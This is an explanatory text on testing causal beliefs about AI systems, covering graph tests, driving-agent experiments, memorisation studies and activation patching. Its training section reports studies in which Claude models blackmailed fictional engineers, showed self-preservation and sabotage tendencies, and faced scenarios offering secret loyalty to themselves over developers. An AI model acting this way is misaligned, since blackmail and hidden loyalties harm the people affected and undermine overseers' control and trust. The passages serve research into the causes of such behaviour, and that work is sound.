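The analyst first uses ordinary records to learn how each variable depends on its direct causes in the graph. During the unusual event, something changes the normal behaviour of one or more variables, called the root causes. Every other variable should still respond to its own causes in the normal way, however extreme its value. For each of these, the analyst calculates the probability of a value at least as extreme, given the values of its direct causes. If q is the smallest of these probabilities and k is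 the number of variables other than root causes, then

p = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose that a bug makes one answer far too long, and that the answer costs more than 99.99% of ordinary answers. If the graph has an arrow from length to cost, the cost is about what we would expect for that length. If the arrow is missing, the graph leaves a one-in-10,000 cost unexplained. With four variables besides length, the p-value is then 1 − 0.9999⁴, or about 0.04%, so we can reject the graph from this one answer. Other versions of the test combine the evidence from all the variables, which works better when a graph has many moderate errors.

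It is hard to learn how a variable responds to extreme values of its causes, especially if it has many causes. Orchard and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that compares how extreme each variable is with how extreme its causes are. This version assumes that no two variables in the graph are connected by more than one path, whichever way the arrows point.

They applied the simpler version to a cloud application whose graph also came from reversing a map of its services. The permutation test found this graph better than random in every scenario. The outlier tests rejected it more often than chance would explain, and under heavy traffic they rejected it for almost all the anomalies. On light measurements from a laboratory data set with a well-understood graph, the outlier tests rejected the graph no more often than they should. The cloud graph may therefore be better than random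 but still wrong, or it may violate the assumption about paths. The cloud graph that Eulig and colleagues used certainly violates it, because it has 39 variables and more than 38 arrows, so there must be a second path somewhere.

The outlier tests can detect a reversed arrow or a missing cause among the variables that the event affected, but they reveal little about the rest of the graph. The analyst also needs to know the root causes, or at least their maximum number. If the analyst picks an event because its values look extreme, those same values must not be used as evidence.

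### Testing one effect from logged runs

A team may care about only one effect in the graph. Software testers have developed a way to check such effects in programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Covasim, an epidemic simulator that several countries used to make decisions about COVID-19. It has 64 inputs, its results vary randomly, and a single run can take hours. A tester can't say how many infections it should predict, but may know how that number should change if, for instance, more people are vaccinated.

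Clark and colleagues estimate the effect of changing a setting from existing runs, whereas the usual method is to run the program many times with each setting. The tester supplies a causal graph, the logged runs and a triple consisting of a cause, an outcome and the expected effect, which can be zero, a direction or a number. Software uses the graph to find which variables to adjust for, estimates the effect with a 95% confidence interval, and compares the estimate with the expected effect.

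The triple is a shorter version of the six-line form for stating a belief, and it omits the population and the method of intervention. For the running example, the triple might be length, accuracy and "a rise of at least five points". In the 200 invented answers, adjusting for difficulty gave a rise of 12.5 points with a margin of error of about 13. The interval includes five, so the result is inconclusive. It also barely includes zero, so a tester who expected no effect would record a pass.

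### Four driving agents and two cars

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to machine learning systems that drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It tested two agents from each of two driving systems, TCP and CARLA Garage. The "trained" agents are machine learning models that drive using cameras and other sensors. The "privileged" agents also receive information a real car would not have, such as the exact positions of other vehicles.

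One belief under test was that the model of car does not affect how many infractions an agent commits. The agents drove existing routes, 300 for TCP and 132 for CARLA Garage, in a Lincoln and a much smaller BMW Isetta. Each run ended at the first infraction. The outcome was the multiplier that CARLA applies to a driver's score, which is 1 for no infraction, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The table gives the effect of switching from the Lincoln to the BMW, with 95% confidence intervals.

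| Agent | Both cars on every route | Each car on half the routes |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, trained | −0.111 (−0.131 to −0.092) | −0.115 (−0.143 to −0.087) |
| CARLA Garage, trained | −0.112 (−0.135 to −0.089) | −0.102 (−0.133 to −0.070) |
| TCP, privileged | +0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) | +0.018 (0.005 to 0.031) |
| CARLA Garage, privileged | +0.006 (−0.003 to 0.015) | +0.003 (−0.010 to 0.016) |

The belief failed for three of the four agents. Both trained agents drove clearly worse in the BMW, a drop about equal to running a red light in 37 more of every 100 drives. This is unsurprising, since they were trained only on the Lincoln. The privileged TCP agent did slightly better in the BMW. The researchers inspected the routes and found that the simulator sometimes placed the car where it was already committing an infraction, such as just in front of a red light. This happened less often to the BMW,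 which is smaller, so the effect was real but had nothing to do with how well the agent drove.

The full comparison was an experiment, since the researchers chose the car and used both cars on every route. The graph only confirmed that they had nothing to adjust for. To imitate less controlled data, they repeated the analysis with the Lincoln on the first half of the routes and the BMW on the second, and all four verdicts stayed the same. This is encouraging, but the verdicts held because the two halves happened to be similar. If the second half had contained harder routes, route difficulty would have been a confounder that the analysis did not adjust for.

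Another test shows how a correct program can fail. CARLA calculates the driving score as

score = penalty multiplier × share of route completed × (1 − share spent outside the lane)

Foster and colleagues checked the multipliers by estimating how much the score rises with the share of the route completed, separately for each type of infraction. When their statistical model included the interaction with time outside the lane, every estimate matched the official multiplier. When they left it out, two tests of the trained CARLA Garage agent failed. The estimate was 0.54 instead of 0.65 for hitting an object, and 0.48 instead of 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. An agent that hits an object and spends a fifth of its route outside the lane gets only 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 for each unit of route completed, so the penalty looks wrong in the simpler model. A test can therefore fail even when it adjusts for the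 right confounders, if the equation has the wrong form.

In the last test, the researchers checked whether a newer version of CARLA needed more real time to simulate each second of driving. The numbers of pedestrians and other vehicles could affect both real and simulated time, but neither system logs them. So the researchers used route length as an instrument, dividing its effect on real time by its effect on simulated time. The newer version was slower for all four agents. For the trained TCP agent, a simulated second took 6.8 real seconds, up from 4.5.

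They then recovered the traffic numbers by changing TCP's code and reading CARLA Garage's, and adjusted for them directly. The instrument's estimates were roughly right, differing from the directly adjusted ones by a median of 0.31 seconds. But estimates with no adjustment differed by only 0.001 seconds, so traffic barely confounded the result and the instrument was not needed.

For the privileged CARLA Garage agent, the instrument and the direct adjustment led to different verdicts. With direct adjustment, the confidence intervals for the two versions overlapped slightly, and the researchers counted this as a pass. That rule is too lenient, because the difference was 0.65 seconds with a margin of error of about 0.50, so the newer version was probably slower for this agent too.

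### Different graphs with the same independences

Even if a graph passes every test, other graphs may pass them too. Two graphs imply the same independences if they have arrows between the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. For example, W → L → C, W ← L → C and W ← L ← C all imply only that wrong turns and cost are independent among answers of equal length. Testing independences therefore can't distinguish these graphs, however much data we have on the three variables.

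Recording another variable can sometimes show whether wrong turns cause length or length causes wrong turns. Suppose the logs include the token limit, and users do not set it according to the question. Higher limits should produce more wrong turns if length causes them, but the limit should be unrelated to wrong turns if they cause length. Using the invented figures, in which 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones have many wrong turns, a higher limit that increased the share of long answers from 40% to 60% would increase the share with many wrong turns from 44% to 56%. An analyst could then use the logs to decide whether to adjust for wrong turns.

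Eulig and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose the extra variable is correlated with all the other variables, but none of them affects it. Then X affects Y without confounding exactly when X and Y are correlated and the extra variable is independent of Y once we hold X fixed. They assume that the graph includes every common cause and that no independences arise by coincidence.

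### Causes and settings missing from the logs

An unlogged common cause can make a graph fail even if all its arrows are correct, because it creates a correlation between variables that the graph leaves unconnected. But in the triangle, a further common cause of length and accuracy would go unnoticed. Recording the token limit would also help here, because the hidden cause would make the limit and accuracy correlated among answers of equal length and difficulty. A direct arrow from the limit to accuracy would produce the same correlation, however, so the analyst would know that the graph was wrong but not whether it was missing a common cause or an arrow.

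Logs also contain little information about settings that nobody has used. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove that more data from the same source cannot determine what would happen in situations that never occur in that source. They trained networks on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit selects which of the other two matters, and the correct label depends on whether the digit it selects is at least five. In the training images, large digits were always coloured close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could get every label right from the colours alone.

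After training on up to 60,000 images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the experimenters recoloured a digit or swapped it for one of the other size, the networks were wrong on 26% of the edits, because they had learned to rely on the colours. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error fell to 3%. A company can get the same benefit in its own logs by routing a small share of requests at random.

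Khanzadeh and colleagues also describe how to choose experiments when several models fit the recorded data. The experimenter repeatedly tests a change for which the remaining models predict different results, then discards the models that were wrong. Eventually the remaining models make the same predictions for every permitted change, and these predictions are correct if the true model was among the original candidates. Reaching this point took an average of 13.6 edits per image in their main tests. If the true model was not among the candidates, the remaining models could all make the same wrong prediction, so the experimenter should also test some changes at random.

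*Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found that misspecified models and untested assumptions were recurring problems. The CARLA study has a related weakness. Its researchers chose the requirements and drew the graph themselves, and they acknowledge that this may make the method look more successful than it would on somebody else's system.

### Passing for lack of data

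A belief that something has no effect is easy to confirm with a small log, because a wide confidence interval will usually include zero. The privileged CARLA Garage agent's pass is stronger evidence, because its interval rules out any improvement above 0.015 and any decline larger than 0.003. With a few dozen runs, the same agent would also have passed, but so might an agent that drove much worse in the BMW.

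A large log creates the opposite problem, because an agent can fail over a difference too small to matter. The privileged TCP agent failed over a difference of 0.013, which few people would care about. As in the six-line form, the tester can avoid both problems by choosing in advance the smallest effect that would matter. With a threshold of 0.03, both trained agents would fail and both privileged agents would pass, because the privileged agents' whole intervals lie within 0.03 of zero.

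Tests of whole graphs need the same caution. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that exact independence is hard to tell from approximate independence with finite data. An analyst who finds no violation should therefore report how large a correlation the test could have detected.

### Exact dependence inside a trained network

If a graph is right, the independences it implies must hold in the data. Faithfulness is the additional assumption that the data contain no other independences. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) lists several ways this assumption can fail. The effects along two paths may cancel, as those of extra calculation and extra wrong turns did in an earlier example, or one variable may be an exact function of others.

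In a trained network, every activation is an exact function of the input, apart from any randomness the designers add. *Factored space models* (2024) explains why this matters with an example in which X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean, and Z is Y plus random noise. The causal graph is X → Y → Z. If we know the mean, also knowing the individual numbers doesn't help us predict Z, as the graph implies. But if we know all the numbers, we already know the mean, so being given it doesn't help us predict Z either. Y and Z are therefore independent given X, even though Y is the direct cause of Z.

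An analyst who assumed faithfulness would delete the arrow from Y to Z. Any causal graph that implies both of these independences would leave Z unconnected to X and Y, but Z depends on them, so no graph matches the data exactly. One extension of d-separation handles variables that are exact functions of their causes, but it does not cover this case.

In a language model, X might be the activations in one layer, Y an estimate of difficulty that the network computes by averaging them, and Z the length of the reasoning, which varies because the model picks tokens at random. Recordings cannot show whether the length depends on the average or on the individual activations in some other way. An ordinary test of whether the average matters with the activations held fixed also fails, because the average is then fixed too and the correlation becomes zero divided by zero.

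When data contain independences that the correct graph does not imply, violating an independence that a graph does imply still counts against that graph, provided that the test works. But passing the test is weaker evidence for a graph, because wrong graphs can match the extra independences. The permutation test is also weaker, since copies of the correct graph with shuffled labels may fit the data as well as the correct graph does, and the correct graph would then count as falsified. People often defend faithfulness, the assumption that there are no such extra independences, by saying that exact coincidences have zero probability if the strengths of the effects vary continuously, but Eulig and colleagues note that this argument fails for deterministic mechanisms.

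This problem is less severe in logs of deployed systems, because users, server load and random sampling all add variation that the logged variables do not determine. Inside a network, recording more activations cannot help, because the average is always completely determined by the activations it is calculated from. An experimenter who can change the activations can avoid the problem by altering individual values while keeping the average the same.

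## Testing beliefs about training by training models differently

The logs of a deployed model can't show how its training data affected it, because every record comes from the same training run. So testing a belief about training data usually requires training a second model.

One such belief is that text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. Language models learn from internet text, including science fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI might deceive people. A model told that it is an AI assistant may then act like the AIs in that text. Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a March 2025 essay. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) credits that essay, and others by Janus, Joe Carlsmith and the blogger nostalgebraist, with inspiring its experiment. Anthropic adopted a version of the belief after its Claude models blackmailed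 fictional engineers in tests. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

A commenter on the December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* disagreed, arguing that an AI with its own goals would seek power no matter what it had read, because power helps with almost any goal.

### Four models and 4,174 questions

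Tice and colleagues trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns). Each model read about 500 billion tokens of web text (pretraining) and then about 50 billion tokens of better-quality text (midtraining). The unfiltered model read this text with any documents about AI left in. For the filtered model, software removed documents with terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", and documents in which a word like "robot" appeared with a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The other two models read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, written by language models, in which an AI faces a temptation. The AI gives in to it in the negative documents and resists it in the positive ones.

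Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions. Each has an acceptable option and a misaligned one, which serves the AI at the expense of the people in charge of it. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Claude based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety. The synthetic documents described the same scenarios as these questions, with thousands of documents per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

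| Model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Negative text added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive text added | 9% | 6% |

Positive text had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. Negative text added six points on the article questions and nothing on the textbook questions. At this stage, the improvement after filtering was the best evidence that negative text does harm.

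### A reversal after further training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant. It used about two million example conversations, followed by pairs of better and worse answers. On the article questions, the unfiltered model now chose the misaligned option 35% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model with positive text 13%. The model with negative text chose it 27% of the time, less often than the unfiltered model, even though its training included the most text about misbehaving AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

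They also trained versions that read the negative text only near the end of training, with a different result.

| When the model read the negative text | Negative tokens | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 27% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 45% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 74% | 46% |

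The models that read negative text late in training were worse than the unfiltered model, which read it throughout, and they stayed worse, although they had read less than a tenth as much of it. This also explains an apparent contradiction with the draft, which reported that the model with negative text remained worse after post-training (60% against 46%), because that model had read the negative text only in midtraining.

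In the draft, extra training on harmless coding and multiple-choice questions undid most of the benefit of post-training for the unfiltered and negative-text models. But in the 2026 paper, which used about six times as much extra training, the benefit lasted.

The results therefore support part of the belief. Text about AI affects which option a model picks, and negative text makes the choices worse if it comes late in training. The results do not support the simpler claim that more negative text makes a model worse. The claim that ordinary internet text about AI does harm is based on comparing the filtered and unfiltered models. After post-training, they differed by four points, or ten if the prompt said "You are an AI assistant."

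### What else differed between the models

Filtering was a fat-handed intervention, because it changed more than the amount of text about misbehaving AI. The blocklist also caught ordinary articles about machine learning, and the researchers filled the gaps with repeats of other documents, so the filtered model read 453.5 billion unique tokens in pretraining instead of 500 billion. A fairer control would remove a random 9.3% of the documents and fill the gaps in the same way. The unfiltered model also began from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) from an earlier project.

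The unfiltered model favoured one position in the list of options more strongly than the other models did. Because the researchers asked each question in both orders, this bias pulls its score towards 50%, but it is unlikely to explain much of the gap. If the model had chosen by position alone on a fifth of the questions, its rate on the rest would still have been about 44%.

The comparison between positive and negative text is better controlled. Both sets of documents described the same scenarios in the same styles and in similar amounts, so neither repetition nor synthetic writing can explain why one model scored 9% and the other 51%. The positive documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action before rejecting it. Both models were therefore trained on text about an AI considering harmful actions, and the text differed mainly in what the AI then did.

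The outcome measure is one of the design's weaker points. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and thousands of training documents about a scenario nearly give away the answer. The textbook questions only partly solve this, since Claude wrote them in the same format about similar risks. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction about virtuous AIs that did not follow the test scenarios, but it worked much less well. A commenter on the draft had guessed that the main result depended heavily on the similarity between documents and questions. The team replied that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how an AI should behave. An experiment using documents with equally dense description, but about unrelated situations, would help to show how much the similarity matters.

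*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when training resembles the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from the training scenarios, the model still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models.

### Placebo text

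An experiment that compares extra text with no extra text can't show whether the content of the text mattered, because any additional training, or any text on the same topic, may change a model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, shows how misleading the comparison can be. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the positive documents from Tice and colleagues, another on the same amount of negative documents, and a third on neither. It then gave all three reasoning training but no safety training.

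On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On five of seven tests of chat behaviour, the models with positive and negative documents had similar results. The model with positive documents did better on a blackmail test, and the one with negative documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On all seven tests, both did at least as well as the model with no documents. OpenAI suggests that any documents on the topic may make alignment more salient to the model. If it had compared only positive documents with none, it might have concluded that good examples improve behaviour.

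At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. This cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Misalignment also fell in a separate test of stories alone, but the comparison model was given no other text in place of the stories, and the researchers say they don't know which features of the stories matter. The success of positive stories also doesn't show that negative ones caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is better evidence about the cause. This fits the idea that the model falls back on what it has read about AIs in general, but the experiment changed the prompt and not the training data.

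The right placebo depends on the belief being tested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines whether fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller data set. Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe, so the study subtracts the misbehaviour of a model fine-tuned on secure code from that of one fine-tuned on insecure code. A good test of the belief about misbehaving AI would have at least three placebos: unrelated text, neutral text about AI, and text about AIs that behave well.

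### How much text, and how many runs

Testing a single dose is risky because it may be too small to have any effect. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the dose from one million to one billion tokens and used unrelated text as a placebo. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that followed the rules of a charter, and another described AIs that chose the cheapest crew.

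After midtraining, the models learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer. The researchers then tested them on cases where the policies conflicted. With 190 million tokens of charter documents, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%. Across the three main models, changing these examples affected behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of charter text, so an experiment that varied only the amount of text would have missed the more important cause.

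The number of training runs matters as much as the dose. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters, and two models trained on the same data with different seeds can behave differently. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition. Their error bars, of one or two points, show how much the score varied across eight wordings of the prompt, but don't measure how much it would vary if someone trained the model again.

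Suppose retraining typically moved the score by four points (one standard deviation). The difference between two single runs would then have a margin of error of about 11 points. The fall from 45% to 9% would far exceed that margin, but the rise from 45% to 51% could easily be chance, as could the eight-point reversal after post-training. With five runs per condition, the margin would be about five points. The four-point figure is invented, and finding the real one for these models would require training some of them again.

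Each model cost about $35,000, so five runs of two conditions would cost about $350,000. Repeating only the later stages is cheaper but leaves out the variation from pretraining. Baines and colleagues also used one seed in most conditions. The same pattern appeared in models of several sizes, which makes their result more convincing but doesn't tell us how precise any one figure is.

### Small models as stand-ins

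Small models take little compute to train, so researchers can do many runs. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters 512 times, each time on a random mixture of data such as coding, mathematics and safety examples. Because they drew the mixtures without looking at the available data or earlier results, nothing about the data could confound the effect of the mixture. They note that this argument is weaker if researchers use earlier scores to choose later mixtures. From these runs they estimated how much each type of data helps, then chose a mixture for a model with seven billion parameters. The larger model did about as well as, or better than, models trained on mixtures from other methods.

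This is good evidence that small models can help find a recipe. It doesn't show that each ingredient has the same effect at both sizes, since a mixture can work well even if the estimates behind it are somewhat wrong.

A small model can also fail to show an effect that appears in larger ones. In the experiments by Baines and colleagues, midtraining had no effect on a model with four billion parameters at any dose they tried, up to 50 million tokens, but it did affect models with 12 billion or more. Someone who had tested only the smallest model would have rejected a belief that was true of the others, so a null result from one small model should count for little. It is safer to use several sizes, predict the result for the next size up, and then train that model to check.

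### When an effect lasts through later training

A text's effect on a model straight after pretraining is a different quantity from its effect on the finished assistant. The negative text that Tice and colleagues added throughout training slightly raised misaligned choices in the pretrained model but lowered them in the finished assistant. A belief about deployed models therefore has to specify the later training as well as the text.

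Anthropic and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI found that the effects of its documents mostly faded on tests unlike the documents. This may be because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which its documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in areas such as maths and coding. That explanation is only a guess, since the documents and tests differed too.

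Baines and colleagues found some support for it, since charter-following collapsed after a few later examples contradicted the charter. But the method of training also mattered. In one model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over the placebo when the model then learned from examples, but by only 8 when it learned from rewards without written reasoning. The rewards didn't favour either policy, so conflict with the charter can't be the whole explanation.

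After the 164 contrary examples, the largest model still described the charter accurately and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change in its behaviour. Researchers who want to know whether an effect has lasted should measure behaviour directly after every stage.

### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something other than the researcher assigns the cause, and the assignment is as good as random. Training runs contain many natural experiments because developers shuffle their data and set arbitrary limits. Anyone with access to the checkpoints can use these experiments without training a model.

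Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the order of the training data to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. The difficulty is that nobody can see how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it. A model also gets better at predicting text that it has never read, so improvement alone does not prove memorisation. The method, called difference in differences, subtracts this general improvement:

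memorisation = (after − before, for texts the model trained on) − (after − before, for texts it never trained on)

"Before" is the last checkpoint before the model reads the texts. In an invented example, the average score for some training texts rises from −2,100 to −2,040, where a higher score means better prediction. Over the same period, the score for unread texts rises from −2,110 to −2,080. Memorisation is then 60 − 30 = 30. Comparing only the final scores would give 40, because the training texts were already ten points easier to predict.

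The method assumes that the model would have improved equally on both groups of texts if it had been trained on neither, which is plausible if chance decided which texts went into which group. One group can be easier than the other, as long as the gap would have stayed constant. The method also assumes that a text has no effect before the model is trained on it, which could fail if a near-copy appeared earlier. Lesci and colleagues reduced that risk by using models trained on data without duplicates.

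Lesci and colleagues studied public models from the Pythia series, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and scored 14,300 training texts and 2,000 texts not used in training at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many of the earlier texts and remembered the most recent ones best. They therefore suggest that developers put text they don't want a model to memorise early in training. Memorisation in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from a model with 410 million parameters, but less well from the two smallest models, which is another reason to test smaller stand-in models at more than one size.

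Lesci and colleagues have also used a cutoff in the vocabulary to study tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens. A common way to build a vocabulary is to rank candidate tokens and keep those above a cutoff. If the cutoff is 32,000, the candidate ranked 31,990th gets its own token and the one ranked 32,010th doesn't, although the two are probably about equally common. They estimate the effect of having a token by comparing how well a model predicts strings just above and just below the cutoff. This design, called regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cutoff. The result applies only to strings near the cutoff, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if a very common word lost its token.

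Both designs work because a single training run contains thousands of texts or strings that can serve as separate cases. Misbehaviour is harder to study this way because it belongs to the model as a whole. If a model becomes more deceptive after training on stories about deceptive AIs, there is no unexposed part of the same model to compare it with. Difference in differences could show whether models memorise such stories more than other text, but finding out whether the stories change behaviour still requires a second model trained without them.

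## Testing beliefs about internal mechanisms by changing activations

Researchers can test a belief about how a model computes its answers by changing the model's activations while it runs, which doesn't require training a second model. They first have to write the supposed algorithm as a causal graph whose intermediate variables lie inside the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher believes that it adds the first two before adding the third. If S is the sum of the first two, the graph is:

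- x → S
- y → S
- S → answer
- z → answer

The strong assumptions are again in the graph's missing arrows, which mean that z does not affect S, and that x and y affect the answer only through S. A researcher can't test these assumptions from the network's answers alone, because a network that added y and z first would give the same answers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain a three-stage method. The researcher states the algorithm as a causal graph, looks for activations that might hold each of its variables, and changes those activations to see whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

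An easier check is to train a probe, a small model that predicts S from the activations at some location. But a probe can show only that the activations are associated with S. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that the network never uses.

### Ablation, patching and interchange

Ablation removes the information in an activation. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the activation's usual level. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs, which removes whatever varies between those inputs and keeps whatever they share. If the network gives a wrong answer after either kind of ablation, that shows that the location matters but does not show what information it holds.

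Activation patching inserts an activation from another run, usually as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs in the detail under study, such as a name.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean one.

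An interchange intervention is a patch for which the algorithm predicts the exact output. These steps test whether the adding network holds S at a location A:

1. Run 4 + 5 + 6 and save the activations at A. If the belief is right, they hold 9.
2. Run 1 + 2 + 3. Left alone, the network answers 6.
3. Run 1 + 2 + 3 again, insert the saved activations at A, and let the later layers finish.
4. Make the same change in the graph. With S = 9 and z = 3, it predicts an answer of 12.

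If the network answers 12, the result agrees with the belief. It also agrees with two other beliefs about what A holds.

| What A holds | Answer after a patch from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer after a patch from 4 + 7 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

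Each number in 4 + 5 + 6 is three more than its counterpart in 1 + 2 + 3, so replacing any two numbers in 1 + 2 + 3 with their counterparts adds six. A patch from 4 + 7 + 9 gives a different answer for every possibility in the table. An experimenter should therefore choose inputs for which rival beliefs imply different answers, or use many random ones.

### Causal abstraction

If the network and the algorithm respond alike to every matched intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. To say which interventions match, the researcher needs a map between the two. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the standard definition. The map sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for the leftovers. For each group except the leftovers, a function translates the activations into a value of the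 algorithm's variable. Setting a variable in the algorithm then corresponds to setting its whole group in the network, and the condition is

translation of (network after the matched intervention) = algorithm after the intervention

In the adding example, the map assigns the activations at A to S and those at another location to z. The condition has to hold for both. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs, so testing every pair of inputs at A alone would take a million tests. Researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

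This accuracy should be compared with a baseline. If A had no effect on the answer, the network would still match the prediction in 6.7% of random pairs, because that is how often two random pairs of digits have the same sum. If A held y + z, the accuracy would also be 6.7% for random pairs, but it would be 100% if every inserted input were the original input with the same amount added to all three numbers, as when 4 + 5 + 6 is inserted into 1 + 2 + 3. For a task with two equally common answers, the baseline is about 50%.

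Networks rarely store a variable in its own separate neurons. If one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b, neither holds a, but rotating the axes recovers it. Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation. It rotates the activations from both runs, exchanges some of the coordinates, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the rotation, so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new pairs. For longer algorithms, Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* also defines recursive interchange interventions, in which the inserted activation comes from a run that was itself patched.

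Interchange interventions can reveal structural differences between networks trained on the same task. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained tricky combinations of "every", "some" and "not". One network got 88% right and the other 46%. Using these interventions, they found part of the expected logical structure in the more accurate network and none in the other.

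### The GPT-2 circuit

The best-known explanation of this kind concerns GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one word's position to another's. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed this ability to a circuit of 26 heads that carries out three steps:

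1. Find all the names (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's effect along chosen routes without changing the other heads. Patching the direct route to the output revealed the "name mover" heads, which copy the answer. Patching the routes into the name movers revealed heads that stop them from copying "John", and further steps revealed heads that detect the repetition. The researchers checked each supposed function with separate tests. When they simulated a name mover focusing on a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

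To test the circuit as a whole, they applied mean ablation to every head outside it. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated. They measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names. It averaged 3.56 for the full model, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The circuit's average differed from this by 0.46, or 13%. The researchers also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether both changed in the same way, and the circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

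Later tests were less favourable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, where its score can be well over 100% of the model's or below zero. The average also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 2 on both. Averaging first gives 80%, while dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

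*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on prompts that the three-step algorithm should be unable to solve. For instance, if both names occurred twice, step 2 would leave nothing to output. The circuit still worked on these prompts and did much better than the full model. The 26 heads clearly contribute a lot to the behaviour, but the three steps can't fully describe how they produce the answer.

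### How many interventions, and which ones

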